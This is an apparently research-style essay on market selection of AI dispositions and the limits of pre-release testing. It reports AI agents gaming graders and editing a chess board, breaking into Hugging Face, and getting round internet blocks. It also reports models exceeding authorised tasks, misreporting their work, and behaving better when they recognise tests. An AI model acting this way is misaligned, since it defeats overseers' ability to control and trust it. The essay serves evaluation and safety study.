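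The episode only partly fits the theory. Selection by approval favoured flattery, but the flattery showed in ordinary conversation, so φ was close to 1 and users soon objected. Agreeableness too mild for people to complain about would be more likely to last.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured how users respond to different levels of flattery. They tested GPT-5.4-mini unmodified and with each of three sets of standing instructions, which told it to put accuracy first, to be gently supportive, or to agree and validate even at the expense of the facts. On one standard test, the unmodified version agreed with users' stated views 71.7 per cent of the time, compared with 54.8 per cent for the accuracy-first version and 89.5 per cent for the most flattering one. When a questioner kept pressing for a different answer, the unmodified version was accurate 59.6 per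 cent of the time, the accuracy-first version 81.9 per cent, and the most flattering version 8.7 per cent.

Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of the four versions and another 198 use one for feedback on emails they had written. People rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the unmodified one. The flattering versions did no better than the unmodified one. Approval seems to rise with agreeableness only up to the ordinary level, which suggests that selection would keep a model near that level and not push it towards the extreme. The ratings came from a single session and don't show who would have switched products. The accuracy-first version's manner may also have lowered its ratings, since it had instructions to point out problems in people's reasoning, though respectfully.

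*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews earlier work in which people trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. The review also finds sycophancy throughout the leading models. We would expect this from a trade-off, but similar training data could also produce it. Naveed and Fain note that the effect of agreement on trust depends on the task and on how the model expresses agreement.

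The harm in crises is harder to measure. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), one group found that AI systems endorse users' actions more often than people do, even when the actions are unsafe or unethical. *Position* describes reports of an assistant affirming an increasingly detached account of reality even as users told it they were frightened or unsure about what was happening to them. These are individual cases, some reconstructed by relatives from the conversations, so we can't use them to estimate φ, how often such crises arise, or to determine whether b exceeds φs.

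The evidence on persistence is mainly about its harms. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment in which models that could not beat a chess program by ordinary play sometimes edited the board. It also reports that in the summer of 2026, about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The intended route was closed for 30 to 40 per cent of the targets, so an agent that kept trying on those targets had to look for another.

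However, an independent investigation found that much of the activity was aimed at understanding or tampering with the grading system, which differs from determination to finish the job. It also found refusals and restraint. Brennan and colleagues caution that the incident does not establish how the agents acquired their behaviour. There is a trade-off only if the trait that leads an agent to bypass a barrier also makes it finish ordinary work. That is plausible, because developers reward agents for completing tasks, but neither example compares more and less persistent agents on ordinary work.

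The evidence on obedience is even thinner. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested agents on a rule under three framings and four levels of enforcement. Overall compliance ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 per cent across models, and every model failed in at least one realistic condition. Some models weighed the rule against the user's framing, institutional authority and urgent deadlines. All three pressures would be present if a chief executive asked an agent to hide a payment before the next day's audit.

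Those results show that authority can weigh against a rule, but they don't show that ordinary obedience is the cause. Following a rule is also a form of obedience, and an agent that strictly followed the company's written payment policy would refuse the chief executive. A buyer who rewards compliance may be selecting for deference to authority or for rule-following. Obedience also helps in some crises, because an obedient agent stops when told to.

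### Selection in a simulated market

Unlike these studies, *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tracked selection as it happened, using traits that were easy to measure. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. In every round, all the agents received the same arithmetic problem, which combined two products of five-digit numbers. The agents all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before a task.

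Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer. In one market, it paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer. In the other, it paid one unit for each token (word fragment) it produced, and wrong answers cost nothing. In this second market, an agent that used the starting average of 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. The experimenters replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose prompt was a rewritten copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. The model rewrote the prompts, with instructions only to introduce variation. Nobody told the agents about the payments, and they had no feedback or memory, so they could not plan to profit.

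A third, neutral condition had no money. Each round, two randomly chosen agents left, and rewritten copies of randomly chosen prompts replaced them. The experimenters ran each condition ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lineages left, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
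| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

The market that charged for tokens made agents terse and less accurate. Across all 1,751 agents that answered at least one problem, accuracy and token use correlated at 0.82, so selecting for short answers also selected for wrong ones. The surviving prompts included "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word". In eight of the ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

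Accuracy also rose in the neutral condition, from 38 to 67 per cent, without any selection. With only ten runs the rise was not statistically significant, but Pilgrim and colleagues cannot rule out that rewriting tends to make prompts more elaborate. Some of the gain in the market with fines may therefore have come from rewriting. Final accuracy in that market was still significantly higher than in the neutral condition, but token use was not. The collapse in the token market is stronger evidence, because selection had to work against any such drift. The traits were also correlated in the neutral condition, at 0.78, so the link between them comes from the model and does not depend on the market.

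Arithmetic is very different from values. Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic problems because models are known to do better on them when they write out the steps, but no comparably firm mechanism connects a pleasant manner with a readiness to hide payments. The harm was also common, with agents giving wrong answers nine times in ten by the end. These errors did not affect selection because s was zero. A common harm that nobody penalises and a harm too rare to matter have much the same effect in the formula, but the experiment directly shows only the first. It used one model, and the experimenters had adjusted the set-up in a pilot. They present the result as a demonstration that such evolution can happen, and say that a market that priced both traits would be a natural next test.

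### Models tuned for an audience's approval

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) came closer to testing values by training two small open models, Qwen and Llama, on what an audience preferred. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, compared two versions of each text, commented on them and chose one. One training method made the model more likely to write the winning version, and another also taught it to predict the comments. GPT-4o then checked the texts for harms such as misrepresentation and disinformation. Unlike in studies of emergent misalignment, the researchers had not added deliberately harmful examples to the training data, and the models had instructions to stay truthful.

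The table gives results for the method that used comments. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean that training gave no advantage.

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Harm measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
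| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Harm rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. The exception is the last row, where engagement rose and disinformation fell. Their abstract makes the sales result look more dramatic by pairing a 6.3 per cent sales gain from one training method with a 14 per cent relative rise in deception from the other.

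A test with real people supports the gain, as they preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons, 28 per cent more often than the reverse. If sales translated directly into future spread, b would be 0.28. Misrepresentation rose by only about a third of a percentage point, so even if every extra case came to light and ended the seller's business, φs would be about 0.003 and selection would strongly favour the trained model.

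The same figures suggest that misrepresentation caused little of the gain in sales. A rise of a third of a point in misrepresentation cannot explain a shift of six points in buyers' preferences, so most of the improved pitches must have won without false claims. The developer might be able to train out those claims and keep most of the sales.

### Finishing the task against keeping the rule

Brennan and colleagues model the conflict between performance and compliance directly. In their model, copies of an agent face a situation in which they can either finish a task or observe a rule of conduct that prevents it. In each generation the environment rewards one of these actions, and the reward is the same for all copies. Copies that took the rewarded action each produce m new copies, and the others produce none. If a share f of the copies finishes the task, and the environment rewards the task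 in a fraction p of generations, the lineage's average growth per generation, in logarithms, is

log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

A lineage's long-run growth rate is highest when f, the share of its copies that choose the task, equals p, the probability that the environment rewards the task. If the environment rewards the task 80 per cent of the time, the fastest-growing lineage has 80 per cent of its copies choose the task. An individual copy does better by always choosing the task, but a lineage in which every copy did so would die out the first time the environment rewarded the rule.

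Shared risk changes the condition for spread. The rule b > φs assumes that a few carriers meet the crisis in each generation. If all of them meet it together in a fraction φ of generations, the disposition spreads in the long run only when

ln(1 + b) > −φ ln(1 − s)

With b at 1 per cent and s at 0.5, the threshold for φ falls from 2 to about 1.4 per cent. If s is 1, no benefit is large enough to prevent eventual elimination, but elimination may take a long time. If the environment rewards the rule once in a thousand generations, a lineage that always finishes the task lasts 1,000 generations on average, and a 1 per cent advantage compounds over that time to a factor of about 21,000.

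Brennan and colleagues also show how an agent can keep a rule in ordinary use and break it when much is at stake. Suppose it weighs the value of the task, u, against the importance of the rule, v, with fixed weights θ and η. Its probability of finishing the task is

1 / (1 + e^(ηv − θu))

For any positive θ this approaches 1 as u grows, even where people never want the rule broken. In their simulated environment, the best fixed weights are 2.18 for the task and 2.98 for the rule. For a rule of importance 2.5, these weights give a violation rate of about 0.5 per cent when the task is worth 1, over half when it is worth more than 3.4, and above 99 per cent when it is worth 6. A buyer who saw only low-value tasks would see almost no sign of the problem.

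An agent that learns separately for each kind of situation avoids this, because it responds to how often people reward the task there and ignores how valuable the task is. Later training can undo what it learned. If people reward the rule on 100 occasions and then reward only the task, the agent takes about 100 more occasions to start breaking the rule at least half the time, but after only 12 it is more likely than not to have broken the rule at least once. With 1,000 earlier occasions, the figures are 1,000 and 37. A developer who checks only what an agent usually does would miss these early violations.

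This model has only two actions, and the agent cannot ask for clarification or refer the matter to a person. The accompanying experiments use small neural networks, and Brennan and colleagues say it remains open whether real language models behave this way.

### Can developers keep the benefit and remove the harm?

When neighbouring genes cause two traits that usually occur together, animal and plant breeders can sometimes separate the traits by finding the rare offspring that inherited one gene without the other. If a single gene causes both traits, they can be separated only by changing how the gene acts. *The hyperfunction theory* (Gems, 2022) describes an example that George Williams imagined, in which a gene deposits calcium in growing bones, helping a young animal escape predators, but later keeps depositing it in the walls of arteries. A mechanism that switched the gene off after growth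 could in principle evolve, but selection late in life is too weak to produce one. An AI system would have a similar switch if it agreed with users on ordinary days but became frank when one of them lost touch with reality.

The evidence suggests developers can often weaken these links. Naveed and Fain raised accuracy under pressure by 22 percentage points through instructions alone, with no detectable loss in the quality of the emails, though users approved of the system less. The Llama model that wrote social media posts gained engagement while its disinformation fell. In the simulated market, a calculator would probably have allowed terse agents to be right, since they needed the extra tokens only for arithmetic. The agent that learns each situation separately also does better than any fixed weighting, but in the simulation it needed about nine encounters with each situation to overtake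 the best fixed weighting. In a situation it has never met, it falls back on whatever tendency it started with.

Even when a developer can build the switch, competition may not favour it. Suppose it works in every crisis but sometimes misfires in ordinary use, making the system needlessly blunt or cautious and reducing its future spread by a proportion c. A system with the switch leaves about 1 + b − c successors and one without it 1 + b − φs, so the switch spreads only if φs is greater than c. At φ = 0.001 and s = 0.5, a switch that drove away one customer in a thousand would lose twice as much spread as it saved, and a rival who left it out would have a slight advantage.

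Penalising failures more heavily raises s, but this has limits too. In the model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), genuine compliance outgrows the alternatives only when the penalty lies between a lower and an upper bound. Above the upper bound, penalties favour systems that only appear aligned or that escape human control, because these avoid the penalties altogether. If the lower bound equals or exceeds the upper one, no penalty lets genuine compliance outgrow the alternatives.

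## Testing for rare behaviour before release

If a developer suspects that a purchasing agent would hide a payment from the board, testers can write the message a dishonest chief executive might send, give the agent invented accounts and see what it does. During the test, the expression frequency φ rises from perhaps one in a thousand to 1. Evolution has no equivalent, though Medawar's padded box, which would keep test-tubes intact until a late flaw could show, comes close.

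Let g be the chance that testers stage the right situation, and k the chance that a system with the disposition shows it to them. If the developer then withholds the system for good, testing adds gk to the disadvantage of having the disposition, which becomes about

φs + gk

With φ = 0.001 and s = 0.5, the market contributes 0.0005 to selection against the disposition. If testers stage the situation one time in five (g = 0.2) and the system reveals the disposition half the time (k = 0.5), testing contributes 0.1, two hundred times as much. The disposition would then fall from half of all systems to 1 per cent in about 46 generations instead of 9,200. Even patchy testing can therefore select against it more strongly than the market does. However, running the same tests more often doesn't raise g, and it may barely raise k if the system recognises the tests.

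### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a model passes all n tests, and the tests are a random sample of its uses after release. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n passes is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn). That chance drops to 5 per cent when pn reaches ln 20, or about 3. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n.

If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.0003. A service with a billion uses a day could fail 300,000 times a day and still have a one-in-twenty chance of passing every test. The true rate may be zero, but lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three billion clean tests. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Rose, 2026) similarly concludes from the scale of use that events developers never saw are likely to become prominent after release.

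Staging the rare situation avoids much of this problem. If a request to hide a payment comes up once in a million uses, 10,000 tests drawn from ordinary use have a 1 per cent chance of including at least one such request. If the agent instead handles 10,000 staged requests well, the upper bound on its failure rate in that situation is 0.0003, which limits failures of this kind to 0.3 a day. Staging raises φ by a factor of a million and tightens the bound by the same factor. This depends on the agent treating a staged request as it would a real one.

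### Forecasting from near misses

A test scored only as pass or fail can miss a measurable weakness. A model that refuses a dangerous request 999 times in a thousand will usually pass if testers ask once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such small failure probabilities to predict failures in deployments far larger than the test.

They begin with each query's *elicitation probability*, p, the chance that the model's answer to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. Testers can estimate it by asking the same question many times, or, for one particular answer, by calculating how likely the model is to produce it. Most queries have a p close to zero, and much of the danger lies in the few with the highest values. The method converts each p to a score,

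ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs such as floods, suggests that among the highest scores the logarithm of S(ψ), the fraction of queries scoring above ψ, follows a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. In a deployment of n queries, the riskiest one should score at about the level that only 1/n of queries exceed, so they set S to 1/n and solve for the score:

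ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

Since a is negative, the score grows with n. Converting it back gives the forecast, p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

A simplified example uses two points instead of ten. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-riskiest query brings out the behaviour once in a thousand tries and the riskiest once in a hundred. If p is the probability that a query brings out the behaviour, −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6, as queries become ten times rarer. If this trend continues, −ln p will fall by a third twice more by the time the model has answered 100,000 queries, to about 2.05. The riskiest query in that deployment would then bring out the behaviour about 13 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for the riskiest query in the test.

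Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time. It was too low, the more dangerous kind of error, 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler baseline that fits a log-normal curve to all the queries rather than only the extreme ones. Some of the method's errors were large, since its average error, measured in powers of ten, corresponded to a factor of about 50.

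They also gave a model 100,000 different sets of standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions that offered a chance to gain power or avoid being switched off. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. This test is closer to the dispositions that matter here, although a model's choice between two written options may not match what it would do.

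The method assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as deployment queries. If a test set is collected in calm months and includes no financial panic, the line fitted to it forecasts only the riskiest query of a larger calm period. The same problem arises with the fine-tuned models from the earlier section that misbehaved only near a cue. If queries without the cue have elicitation probabilities near zero, their tail gives little warning of how the model behaves when the cue is present. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study such shifts in distribution. Their deployments were also at most a thousand times larger than their tests, while a billion daily uses is a million times more than a thousand tests.

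Several groups have since extended the approach. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 30 per cent of a set of 7,725 harmful requests to reliably predict the worst risk in the other 70 per cent, though it extrapolated much less far. The method in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) gives precise probabilities for individual events, which could be used in forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes the agents themselves so that a small set of tasks predicts their worst failures.

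In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behaviour in stages. They send a model random prompts, keep those that drew the most extreme responses, generate variations on them and repeat. If each round keeps one prompt in ten, three rounds are enough to reach behaviour that one random prompt in a thousand would trigger. As few as 200 queries were enough to estimate how often a model produces runaway, very long answers. The prompts are strings of words assembled from another model's vocabulary, so Eshra and colleagues offer their probabilities for comparing models under identical conditions, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

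### Replaying real conversations

Developers can come closer to meeting the same-distribution assumption by testing on real traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with an existing OpenAI model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. Automated graders counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers ran the same graders on the new model's real conversations. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

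When a fault's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84 per cent of the time. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that earlier models had handled badly, covers only disallowed content such as sexual material. For faults of that kind whose rates changed as much, the simulation was right 92 per cent of the time and the usual test 54 per cent. The simulation was less accurate on exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. It also predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the live one, which engineers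 may be able to fix.

Outsiders can run a less accurate version of this test. Predictions based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's private data. A large buyer or a regulator could therefore do some of this selection without access to the developer's logs.

Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of one million conversations is still unlikely to show a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million. The chance of missing it is about 90 per cent. Replayed conversations are also poor at revealing failures that depend on abilities the old model lacked, because nobody asked the old model to use them.

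### Situations nobody thought to stage

If a crisis does not appear in ordinary traffic, testers have to think of it before they can test for it. Suppose they run 500 trials of each of 20 staged crises, and the model passes all 10,000. For predicting behaviour in a new kind of crisis, n in the 3/n rule is 20, the number of kinds tested. Even if those 20 were a random sample of the crises the model will meet, the exact upper bound at 95 per cent confidence would be 14 per cent, so about one kind of crisis in seven could still bring out the disposition. The sample is not random, because testers pick crises that they can imagine and build.

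Testers often learn which scenarios to stage from failures that have already happened. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a scenario to check whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would exceed its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Behaviour that common would probably have shown within a handful of runs if someone had staged the scenario earlier.

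Automated search can raise g by finding prompts that trigger a given behaviour, without a person having to think of them. Jones and colleagues point out that it can find triggers too rare ever to arise in practice, and can miss real ones by searching in the wrong place. Someone also has to specify the behaviour to search for.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, then k, the chance that it shows a bad disposition to testers, falls. In September 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes remarked that a task looked like a test of alignment, and that these remarks affected how often it misbehaved. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026),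 a post on OpenAI's research blog, traced the habit to a stage of training aimed at capability. During that stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model voiced this suspicion rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, though the training included no alignment tests, while the share on capability tests stayed at zero.

Newer measurements suggest that models can recognise far more tests than they remark on.

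| Measure | In tests | In real use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, asked directly, classifies a transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% | Williams and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests) | 0.018% | Williams and colleagues |
| Internal signs of test recognition in an Anthropic model | about 26% (a standard set of coding problems) | under 1% | *The Evaluation Differential* |
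| Claude Opus 4.7 voices recognition | about 9% (one alignment test) | not reported | *The Evaluation Differential* |

The last two rows give figures published by Anthropic and collected in *The Evaluation Differential* (2026). *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) made a wider comparison, asking 12 models to classify 746 transcripts as tests or real use. The score is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest. Li and colleagues regard this as an upper bound, because a model that can spot a test when asked may never consider the question unprompted.

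Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested changed how often it acted covertly, and others that found at most a small effect on the answers of open models. Li and colleagues note that a model may even behave worse in a simulation because it detects that its actions there have no consequences.

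In the worst case, a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Suppose it would misbehave in one real crisis in ten. If it never recognised a staged crisis as a test, testers would need about 30 trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. If it recognised 99 per cent of staged crises, they would need about 3,000 trials, and if it recognised all of them, no number of trials would reveal a failure.

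Replaying real conversations largely avoids the problem of models recognising tests. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, all three measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real traffic. But replayed conversations are convincing because they are ordinary, and a staged crisis is not. Suppose testers run 10,000 versions of a crisis that will really happen ten times while the model is in service. A model given those numbers should put the chance that any one crisis is a test at 99.9 per cent, however realistic the details. It would therefore mistake the ten real crises for tests, which is good if it behaves well in tests but bad if it treats them as games.

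Testing may also make test recognition more common. If two models share a harmful disposition and only one recognises tests and behaves well in them, the developer is more likely to release that one. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that training may have a similar effect, because reasoning about how a task is scored may help a model earn high scores. In one staged scenario, which tempted o3 to falsify a log, the model's misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent between the end of its capability training and its release. Its voiced reasoning about scoring and oversight also fell, from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. They cannot yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had stopped writing that reasoning down.

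### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Tests can still stop a release. In late September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. In some tests the model described its actions inaccurately, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

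The case bears on the trade-off between persistence and restraint, for which the previous section found evidence mainly on the harmful side. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the new model was less likely to ease off when a task became difficult, and that OpenAI had to choose between persistence and avoiding unauthorised actions. The benefit and the harm appeared in the same model, but two versions of a model differ in many ways, so one comparison cannot show that persistence caused the harm.

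OpenAI was selecting against a fairly common fault. Overstepping a task and misreporting the work can happen on any long assignment, so testers did not need an unusual crisis to see them. Testing puts a much looser limit on how often rarer faults occur. OpenAI's safety report on the earlier GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, and a fault that never appeared in that many tasks could still occur in one task in 18,000. According to the same report, evaluation awareness also limits what its alignment tests can show. OpenAI was under unusual pressure when it made the decision, having just halted training of its most capable models after an agent got round a block on internet access.

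After shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI planned to keep the underlying base model and train it further with reinforcement learning for later versions of GPT-6, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. Nearly two months later, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it described as its most capable model for complex professional work. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) adds that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. Bloomberg did not report how GPT-6.2 did on the tests that GPT-6.1 had failed or whether both models came from the same base. If they did, failing the tests delayed a release from that base by about two months. Further training could then have corrected the faults testers had seen, but any disposition they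 had missed would have passed to the new model unless that training happened to remove it.

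## The delay between release and the discovery of a failure

If pre-release tests miss an agent's willingness to hide payments, its users may still discover it. Their discovery counts against the agent only if the agent can still lose customers and influence its successors. The delay before discovery therefore matters mainly relative to how long a system stays in service, which can be very short for AI systems.

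### A simple model of the lag

Suppose that in every week after release there is the same small chance, 1/L, that someone discovers a given flaw. The average lag is then L weeks, and the chance that nobody has found the flaw after T weeks is about e^(−T/L). If a system is on sale for T weeks, the share of its flaws that come to light in that time is

1 − e^(−T/L)

If L is 12 weeks, about 44 per cent of flaws are discovered within 7 weeks of a model going on sale and about 87 per cent within 25 weeks. Both periods are real figures for how long models last, but they measure different things.

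The seven-week figure comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines scores on more than 50 benchmarks into one index of capability. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 other models took the lead, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Epoch counts any improvement as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, so a stricter count would make some leads moderately longer.

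OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026 and retired it from ChatGPT and Codex on October 14, after 174 days, or about 25 weeks. GPT-5.1 lasted about 17 weeks in ChatGPT, according to the dates in OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, while o3 was due to leave after about 71 weeks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade* (2026).

The first figure shows how long a model stays ahead of all rivals, and the second shows how long one company keeps a model in its own apps. A buyer who always wants the most capable system would switch every few weeks. Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* points out that GPT-5.5 stays available through OpenAI's programming interface (API), so a company that has built its purchasing agent on the API can wait much longer. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* scheduled a version of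 GPT-4 dated June 2023 to shut down in October 2026, more than three years later.

| Average lag L | Found within 7 weeks | Found within 25 weeks | Found within 71 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 83% | 99.8% | almost all |
| 12 weeks | 44% | 87% | 99.7% |
| 1 year | 13% | 38% | 74% |
| 4 years | 3% | 11% | 29% |

Developers may need to learn of a failure sooner than any of these columns suggests. GPT-5.5 came seven weeks after GPT-5.4, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-5.5*, and GPT-5.6 followed two months later. Work on a successor presumably begins before its predecessor is released, so even if users find a flaw in the first month, that may be too late to affect the next model's training.

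A late discovery also costs a system less. Suppose a system gains customers and successors at a steady rate while it is on sale, and that discovery of the flaw stops this at once. The share of its total spread that it can expect to lose is

1 − (L/T) · (1 − e^(−T/L))

With L at 12 weeks, the loss is 24 per cent for a system on sale for 7 weeks and 58 per cent for one on sale for 25. With L at four years, the losses are under 2 per cent and about 6 per cent. In the earlier market of 20 competitors, chance outweighs selection when the disadvantage is well below 5 per cent. So in a market that replaces its leader every few weeks, selection hardly acts against a flaw that takes years to find, however severely buyers react once they know.

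### What goes into L

The lag has two parts. People have to wait until the triggering situation arises, which takes W weeks on average, and then they need time to notice the failure, trace it to the system and report it. If this second part takes a fixed D weeks, the share of flaws that come to light during T weeks on sale is

1 − e^(−(T − D)/W)

and it is zero if T is shorter than D. With W at 12 weeks and no delay in tracing, the results are again 44 and 87 per cent. If tracing also takes 12 weeks, they fall to zero and about 66 per cent. Better incident reporting can shorten D, but only staging the situation can shorten W. For a financial panic that comes once in ten years, W is 520 weeks, and under 5 per cent of the relevant flaws would come to light in 25 weeks even if everyone recognised the failure instantly.

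An average L can also mislead when some flaws are much harder to find than others. Suppose that, on average, nine flaws in ten take 2 weeks to find and the tenth takes 102. The overall average is still 12 weeks, and people find 92 per cent of all flaws in 25 weeks on sale. But they find almost all the easy ones and only 22 per cent of the hard ones, which are the kind that show only in rare situations.

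### Four incidents from 2026

Several incidents in 2026 have dates that allow a rough estimate of the second part of the lag.

| Incident | When it happened | When it came to light | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' intrusion at Hugging Face | July 11 to 13 | OpenAI traced it on July 20 | 7 to 9 days |
| Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | The government learned of it on September 10 | 12 weeks |
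| Anthropic's test incidents | From April | Anthropic disclosed them on July 30 | 13 to 17 weeks from the earliest |
| Google's incident | May | Confirmation came in September | 13 to 22 weeks |

The intervals average between 10 and 13 weeks, depending on the exact days in April, May and September, so 12 weeks is a reasonable round number for L if these cases are typical. However, the intervals end at different kinds of event. One ends on the day a developer recognised its own agents' work, another on the day an affected government heard of the failure, and the other two on dates of public disclosure or confirmation, by which time the developer may have known for a while.

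The start of the interval is just as uncertain. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, linked it to the intrusion the next day and announced this on July 21. Measured from the start of the intrusion, OpenAI's delay was nine days. But OpenAI's August technical report traces related behaviour back to May 8, when an agent with an impossible task first tried to get round its internet block. Around May 26 an internal team saw agents using the internet when they should not have. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. After another alert on July 5, responders shut down the service that the agents had taken over. The cybersecurity evaluations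 resumed on July 7, and agents were on the public internet again a day later.

The lag to July 20 is 73 days measured from May 8, 55 from May 26, and 23 from the June alert. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. Most of the delay was therefore in understanding what people had already seen. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the full account came out on August 26, together with an analysis by the research firms METR and Redwood Research.

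We know about these four cases because somebody found them and they were serious enough to report, so they are not a representative sample of failures. All four involve intrusions or security tests, where logs and alarms exist. A model that gives bad advice in a bankruptcy leaves much less evidence. The cases also cannot be used to estimate the time from release to discovery, because two arose in developers' own tests and the model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

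Flaws that nobody has discovered yet are missing from the data, which makes the average lag look much shorter than it is. Suppose 100 flaws first showed at the beginning of April, each with a constant chance of discovery and a true average lag of a year. By the end of September, 26 weeks later, about 39 of them will have come to light, with an average lag of about 12 weeks. An observer would see much the same average as in the table above and conclude that flaws surface in three months, when most of them are still hidden. If the chance of discovery is constant, the average lag among known cases can't exceed 13 weeks in a window of that length, however long the true average is. The incidents of 2026 are thus compatible with an L of 12 weeks and with one many times longer.

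### Drugs and software

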